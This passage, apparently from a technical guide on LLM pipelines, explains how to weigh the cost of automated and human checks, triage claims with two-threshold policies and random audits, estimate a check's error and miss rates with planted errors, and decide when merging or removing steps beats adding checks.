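The design that uses the fewest calls may not be the fastest. Suppose a model call takes ten seconds and a check takes five. The 20-step chain then takes about 200 seconds without checks and 330 with one check per step. With two checks per step, it takes about 350 seconds if they run at the same time, and about 455 if they run one after the other and the second is skipped when the first rejects the output. Skipping saves only one call out of 47, because most outputs are correct and need both checks. Parallel checks are usually the better choice when someone is waiting for the answer.

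Human review takes far longer than either. If a pipeline produces 1,000 claims a day and a person needs three minutes for each, reviewing a day's claims takes 50 hours. *NOVA* (2026), an analysis of AI systems that search for new knowledge, makes the general point that when checking takes far more resources than generating, the speed of checking limits the whole system. Speeding up the writing steps would then only lengthen the review queue. Tracing every claim automatically instead would also be expensive, since VeriTrail cost about a dollar or more per claim with GPT-4o.

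A pipeline can use a cheap check to decide which claims a person needs to see. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues show in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) that if the check's score is a reliable probability that a claim is correct, the best policy has two thresholds. The pipeline accepts claims that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a costlier check, such as human review.

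The policy also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the costly check. Without these audits, nobody would look at accepted claims, so the miss rate could rise unnoticed. In the example of 1,000 daily claims, if 100 fall between the thresholds and the person audits 2 percent of the other 900, the checking time drops from 50 hours to about six.

Kiyani and colleagues tried this on small Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit can make the rest unsolvable. Running the resource-intensive check on every step solved 44.2 percent of the puzzles and took 5.32 intensive checks per puzzle. Their policy solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 intensive checks per puzzle, 46 percent fewer. The light check alone solved 33.6 percent. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the light check's scores were less decisive, accuracy was 60 percent with two intensive checks per problem and 63.5 percent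 with 2.8.

The method assumes the costly check is always right, but a tired reviewer will sometimes be wrong. It also controls errors only on average, so it could perform well on claims about numbers while letting through most of the invented causes. A team should count the two kinds of claim separately.

### Measuring the error rates

None of the formulas is useful without estimates of e, m and r. A team can get all three from one set of labelled outputs:

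1. Draw a random sample of outputs from one step, and have a person compare each with its source. The share that is wrong estimates e.
2. Run the check on the correct ones. The share it rejects estimates r.
3. Copy the correct ones and plant one error in each, such as a figure from the wrong year, a wrong unit, a reversed "rose" or an unsupported cause. The share that the check accepts estimates m, and the team should record it for each type of error.
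4. Make harmless changes to other copies, such as writing $63.1 billion as $63,100 million. If the check rejects these, it is reacting to the wording.
5. Run the check on the naturally wrong outputs from the sample and compare the result with the planted ones.

*AgentSynth* (2025) tested a model judge in a similar way, by altering the results of computer tasks that people had confirmed as successful. The judge accepted 12 percent of near misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name, and 94 percent of harmless variants. So m is about 12 percent for subtle errors, and r is about 6 percent.

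Comparing artificial errors with natural ones matters because a check can accept the two at different rates, as the model judge did in the GPT-6 Astra tests. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) builds test sets of both kinds. It collects natural errors by running its pipeline until the check has rejected 200 outputs or accepted 1,000, and it makes artificial ones by reversing a relation, omitting a fact, inserting a false one or cutting the text short. The rejected outputs alone can't be used to calculate the check's miss rate, because they don't include the errors it accepted.

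When a pipeline uses two checks, the team should run both on the same labelled outputs and count how often both accept. The formulas for attempts and accepted errors still hold if a and b are these measured shares, so the team need not assume the checks are independent.

Song (2026) reports such a test in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using the 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Two reviews by the model that had written the documents and programs found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The scoring also counted real but unplanted defects as false alarms, which inflates r, so a person should read the apparent false alarms before anyone relies on that number.

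A miss rate measured on a small sample is imprecise. If a check misses 20 of 100 planted errors, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 28 percent. In the 20-step example with one check, the failure rate would then be between about 12 and 26 percent.

Once a team knows m and r, it can follow e from the share of outputs that the check accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical correction for this. If p is the share accepted, then

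e = (1 − r − p)/(1 − r − m).

In the example, the check accepts 91.25 percent of first attempts, and the correction puts e at 0.0375/0.75, or 5 percent. Treating every rejection as an error would put it at 8.75 percent. If acceptance fell to 87.5 percent while m and r stayed the same, e would have doubled to 10 percent.

Lee and colleagues find that about 200 labelled cases can narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points in one typical setting, which is too wide when the error rate is only 5 percent. By their variance formula, 100 correct and 100 wrong cases would give a margin of about 5 points either way in the example, while having a person label 200 random outputs directly would give about 3. The correction is therefore better for noticing large changes than for making the first estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes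 unstable when a check barely distinguishes right from wrong, because the correction's denominator is close to zero.

### When fewer steps beat more checks

Removing a step eliminates its call, its check and its chance of error. Halving the unchecked chain to ten steps lowers its failure rate from 64 to 40 percent and halves the number of calls from 20 to 10. But removing steps can't replace checks entirely. An unchecked chain could have only four steps if it had to match the 20 percent failure rate of the checked 20-step chain.

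Merging two steps into one call is different, because the merged step has more to do and may err more often. Two steps at 5 percent each have a combined error rate of 9.75 percent. If the merged step's error rate is no higher, merging all twenty steps in pairs and checking each result once gives the same 20 percent failure rate with 17 calls instead of 33. This assumes that a merged call and its check cost no more than before, and that the check misses no more errors.

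With a strong model, this choice can be close. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem used the previous answer. When the model solved a whole chain in one call, it got the final answer right in 65 of 70 chains. When it solved one problem at a time, with only the earlier results it needed and a model check after each problem, it got all 70 right. The single call used 1,311 input tokens per chain, and the checked version used 3,217.

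All five differences favour the stepwise version, which would happen by chance about one time in 32 if the methods were equally good. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of splitting the work. A third version worked step by step without checks but repeated the entire history at each step. It got 67 right and used 35,124 input tokens, so splitting the work doesn't guarantee better results or lower token use. The single call is the obvious choice for a task where a 7 percent failure rate is acceptable.

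Some model steps should be removed or replaced before anyone considers checking them. In the Boeing pipeline, a few lines of code can calculate the growth rate, so no model can get the division wrong. The reviewer step has no filing to compare with, so its model call would be more useful in a check that has one. The step that reads figures from the filing should stay separate from the one that writes the text, because merging them would remove the list of figures that a gate could check before the writing starts and the intermediate text that could show where a wrong figure began.
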